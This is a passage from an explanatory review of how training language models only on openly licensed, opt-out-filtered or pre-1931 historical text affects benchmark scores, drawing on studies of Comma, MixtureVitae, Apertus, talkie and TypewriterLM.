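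The rival models date from 2023 and 2024, and Kandpal's group could use later knowledge of how to filter and mix data, so these comparisons may favour Comma. In a smaller, fairer experiment, the group trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. One collection was FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of web pages. FineWeb beat the Comma mix by 8.3 points on HellaSwag and 7.6 on PIQA, and these two gaps account for nearly three-quarters of its total lead across seven tests. The two tied on ARC, and the Comma mix was 0.4 points ahead on MMLU.

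The token counts were equal, so the loss must come from what the text contains. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. This fits Fan's results, where filtering slightly raised the share of personal blogs and the HellaSwag score stayed at 42.0. But hobby blogs have both a distinctive subject and a chatty style, so the experiment doesn't show whether Comma's loss came from having too little text about hobbies or too little chatty prose.

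### Filling the gaps with synthetic text

*MixtureVitae* (2025) describes another corpus built mainly from permissively licensed text. Its developers found little reasoning or dialogue in such sources, so they added synthetic examples of both, made with permissively licensed models. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares MixtureVitae with other collections by training models of the same sizes on the same numbers of tokens. The Comma mix and another openly licensed corpus did worse than every curated web collection at every size, while MixtureVitae nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on average.

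Within that average, MixtureVitae led by 13 points on MMLU and 28 on CommonsenseQA, two tests that respond strongly to training on instruction-like text, but trailed by an average of 5 points on the other nine. The synthetic text evidently taught the model to handle certain kinds of question, but it didn't replace what ordinary web pages provide. These mixed results also weaken the idea that a licence alone predicts how good a model will be.

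*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a smaller, 1.8-billion-parameter successor to Comma trained on about 170 billion tokens of the Common Pile. In the paper's comparison, it scored best among open models of its size, but lower than the 7-billion-parameter Comma and the models that the paper classes as a copyright risk.

### Apertus and opt-outs at scale

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), who include some of Fan's co-authors, ran a much larger test of the opt-out rule in *Apertus*. They trained Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They checked the robots.txt files of up to a million English domains and a million others, and applied the January 2025 rules to pages going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. They also used only permissively licensed code and removed the most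 toxic 5% of web documents in nine languages.

The table gives scores before fine-tuning. OLMo 2 is another fully open model, with mostly English training text.

| Model | General language (average) | MMLU | INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 63.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 71.9 | 53.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
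| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 71.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 | 69.7 |

The smaller Apertus model roughly matched Llama, but Apertus 70B scored 11 points below Llama and 18 below Qwen on MMLU. Compute explains very little of this shortfall. Apertus and Llama 3.1 were both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and OLMo 2 32B, trained on about 6 trillion, beat Apertus 70B on MMLU with less than a fifth of the compute.

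The opt-outs probably don't explain why the larger Apertus fell so far behind Llama either, because the smaller one followed the same rule and came within 2 points of Llama on MMLU. The language mix doesn't explain it, since both sizes devoted about 40% of their training text to languages other than English. The training settings are a more likely cause, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they had no time to work out how the learning rate should change with scale. Removing the blocked text might also hurt a larger model more, and ruling that out would require training an otherwise identical 70-billion-parameter model on the full corpus.

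The gap was wider after fine-tuning. On coding and mathematics, Apertus 70B averaged 54.4, compared with 74.3 for Llama 3.3 70B and 76.3 for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. The Apertus team points out that most of the other models had been trained using reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, while theirs had not.

CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, it continues the pretraining of the first version, with 4 trillion more tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion more for the larger one. The model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, lists better instruction following and tool use but leaves benchmark results for a later report, so the release did not show how far the new version had caught up. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that version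 2.0 is due in 2027.

### A model that stops at 1930

Works published before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States, which makes the end of 1930 a convenient cut-off. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and other text from before 1931. They also trained a modern model for comparison, which most of this research lacks. It has the same architecture and was trained on the same number of tokens, taken from FineWeb (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*).

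talkie did worse than its twin on average. Some of the questions were unfair to it, since nobody in 1930 could have answered them, and removing these roughly halved the gap. On the remaining questions, talkie did about as well as the twin at basic language understanding and arithmetic. The rest of the gap was mainly in knowledge.

Levine's group also tested whether a model trained on no computer programs could learn to write them from examples. They put a few Python functions in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. The dated models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. They were still a long way from general programming ability, as every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote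 the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that it could apply the idea of an inverse.

The twin was trained on the same amount of text as talkie, but the two corpora still differ in several ways. One difference, unrelated to subject or style, is transcription errors. All the old text had to be scanned, and the software that turns scans into characters makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on raw scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Adding similar errors to the twin's web pages would show how much of talkie's deficit comes from the scans.

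### Old facts and old prose

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, separated the effect of a test's subject matter from the effect of its style. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library. They had no matching model trained on modern text, so they changed the test. They removed HellaSwag questions that needed knowledge from after 1800, keeping timeless scenes such as cooking and fishing, and then had a Claude model rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in the prose of the period.

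| Model | Original questions | Timeless subjects only | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern subjects from the test hardly changed the scores, but rewriting its prose cut GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM from 12.0 points to 1.2. The rewritten test disadvantages modern models about as much as the ordinary test disadvantages dated ones, so a fair estimate of the gap is probably between 1.2 and 12.0 points. The rewriting may also have changed how hard the questions were. Still, this study comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of style, and it shows that the effect can be large.

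This result seems to conflict with Levine's finding that removing anachronistic questions halved the gap. The findings probably differ because HellaSwag tests whether a model can predict what happens next in an ordinary scene, which requires few facts tied to a particular period, while Levine's group also used tests of knowledge.

Old text also contains very few examples of someone answering questions helpfully, and modern chat data would bring in modern knowledge. Luo's group therefore built 1,000 example answers using only words from passages published before 1914, plus a short list of function words. They then asked TypewriterLM about 576 historical events from before the cut-off. It gave correct information about 6.1% of them before fine-tuning, and about 20.5% after fine-tuning on these answers and 30 period dialogues. The facts must mostly have been in the model already, so a missing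 style of this kind can be supplied with fairly little data.

Both models learned some things from after their cut-off dates. talkie learned that Roosevelt was president in 1936 and that Germany was later divided. TypewriterLM learned of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, apparently because a library catalogue dated a long-running series by its first volume. Luo and colleagues found such leaks for no more than 0.9% of later events in any model they tested, so the leaks can't have raised the scores by much.

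### How far the text stretches

None of these experiments isolates the effect of having less text. Fan's comparisons, the 28-billion-token test of the Comma mix and talkie's twin each train the models being compared on equal numbers of tokens, which removes that effect. Fan and colleagues still had 4.5 trillion permitted tokens, more than any of their runs used, so losing 8% is very unlikely to have left them with too little text.

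Kandpal's group did run short of distinct text. From the amounts they list, the mix for the smaller Comma run contained roughly 315 billion distinct tokens, so they repeated many sources six times to reach 1 trillion. The longer run repeated some sources up to 16 times. Its average score was 2.7 points higher, but its ARC Challenge score was 7 points lower. It also used a larger batch size, and a shorter run with that batch size did worse on ARC too, so repetition may not be the cause. A clean test would be to train two models on the same web text for equally long, but limit one to a few hundred billion distinct tokens, repeated to fill the run.

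The supply of licensed and historical text is growing. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, and Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. But the filtered Common Pile holds only about 460 billion tokens, roughly one-eightieth of Qwen3's training data. Comma's developers could not have closed the gap with Qwen3 just by using 20 times as much compute, because they would have had almost no new text to train on.
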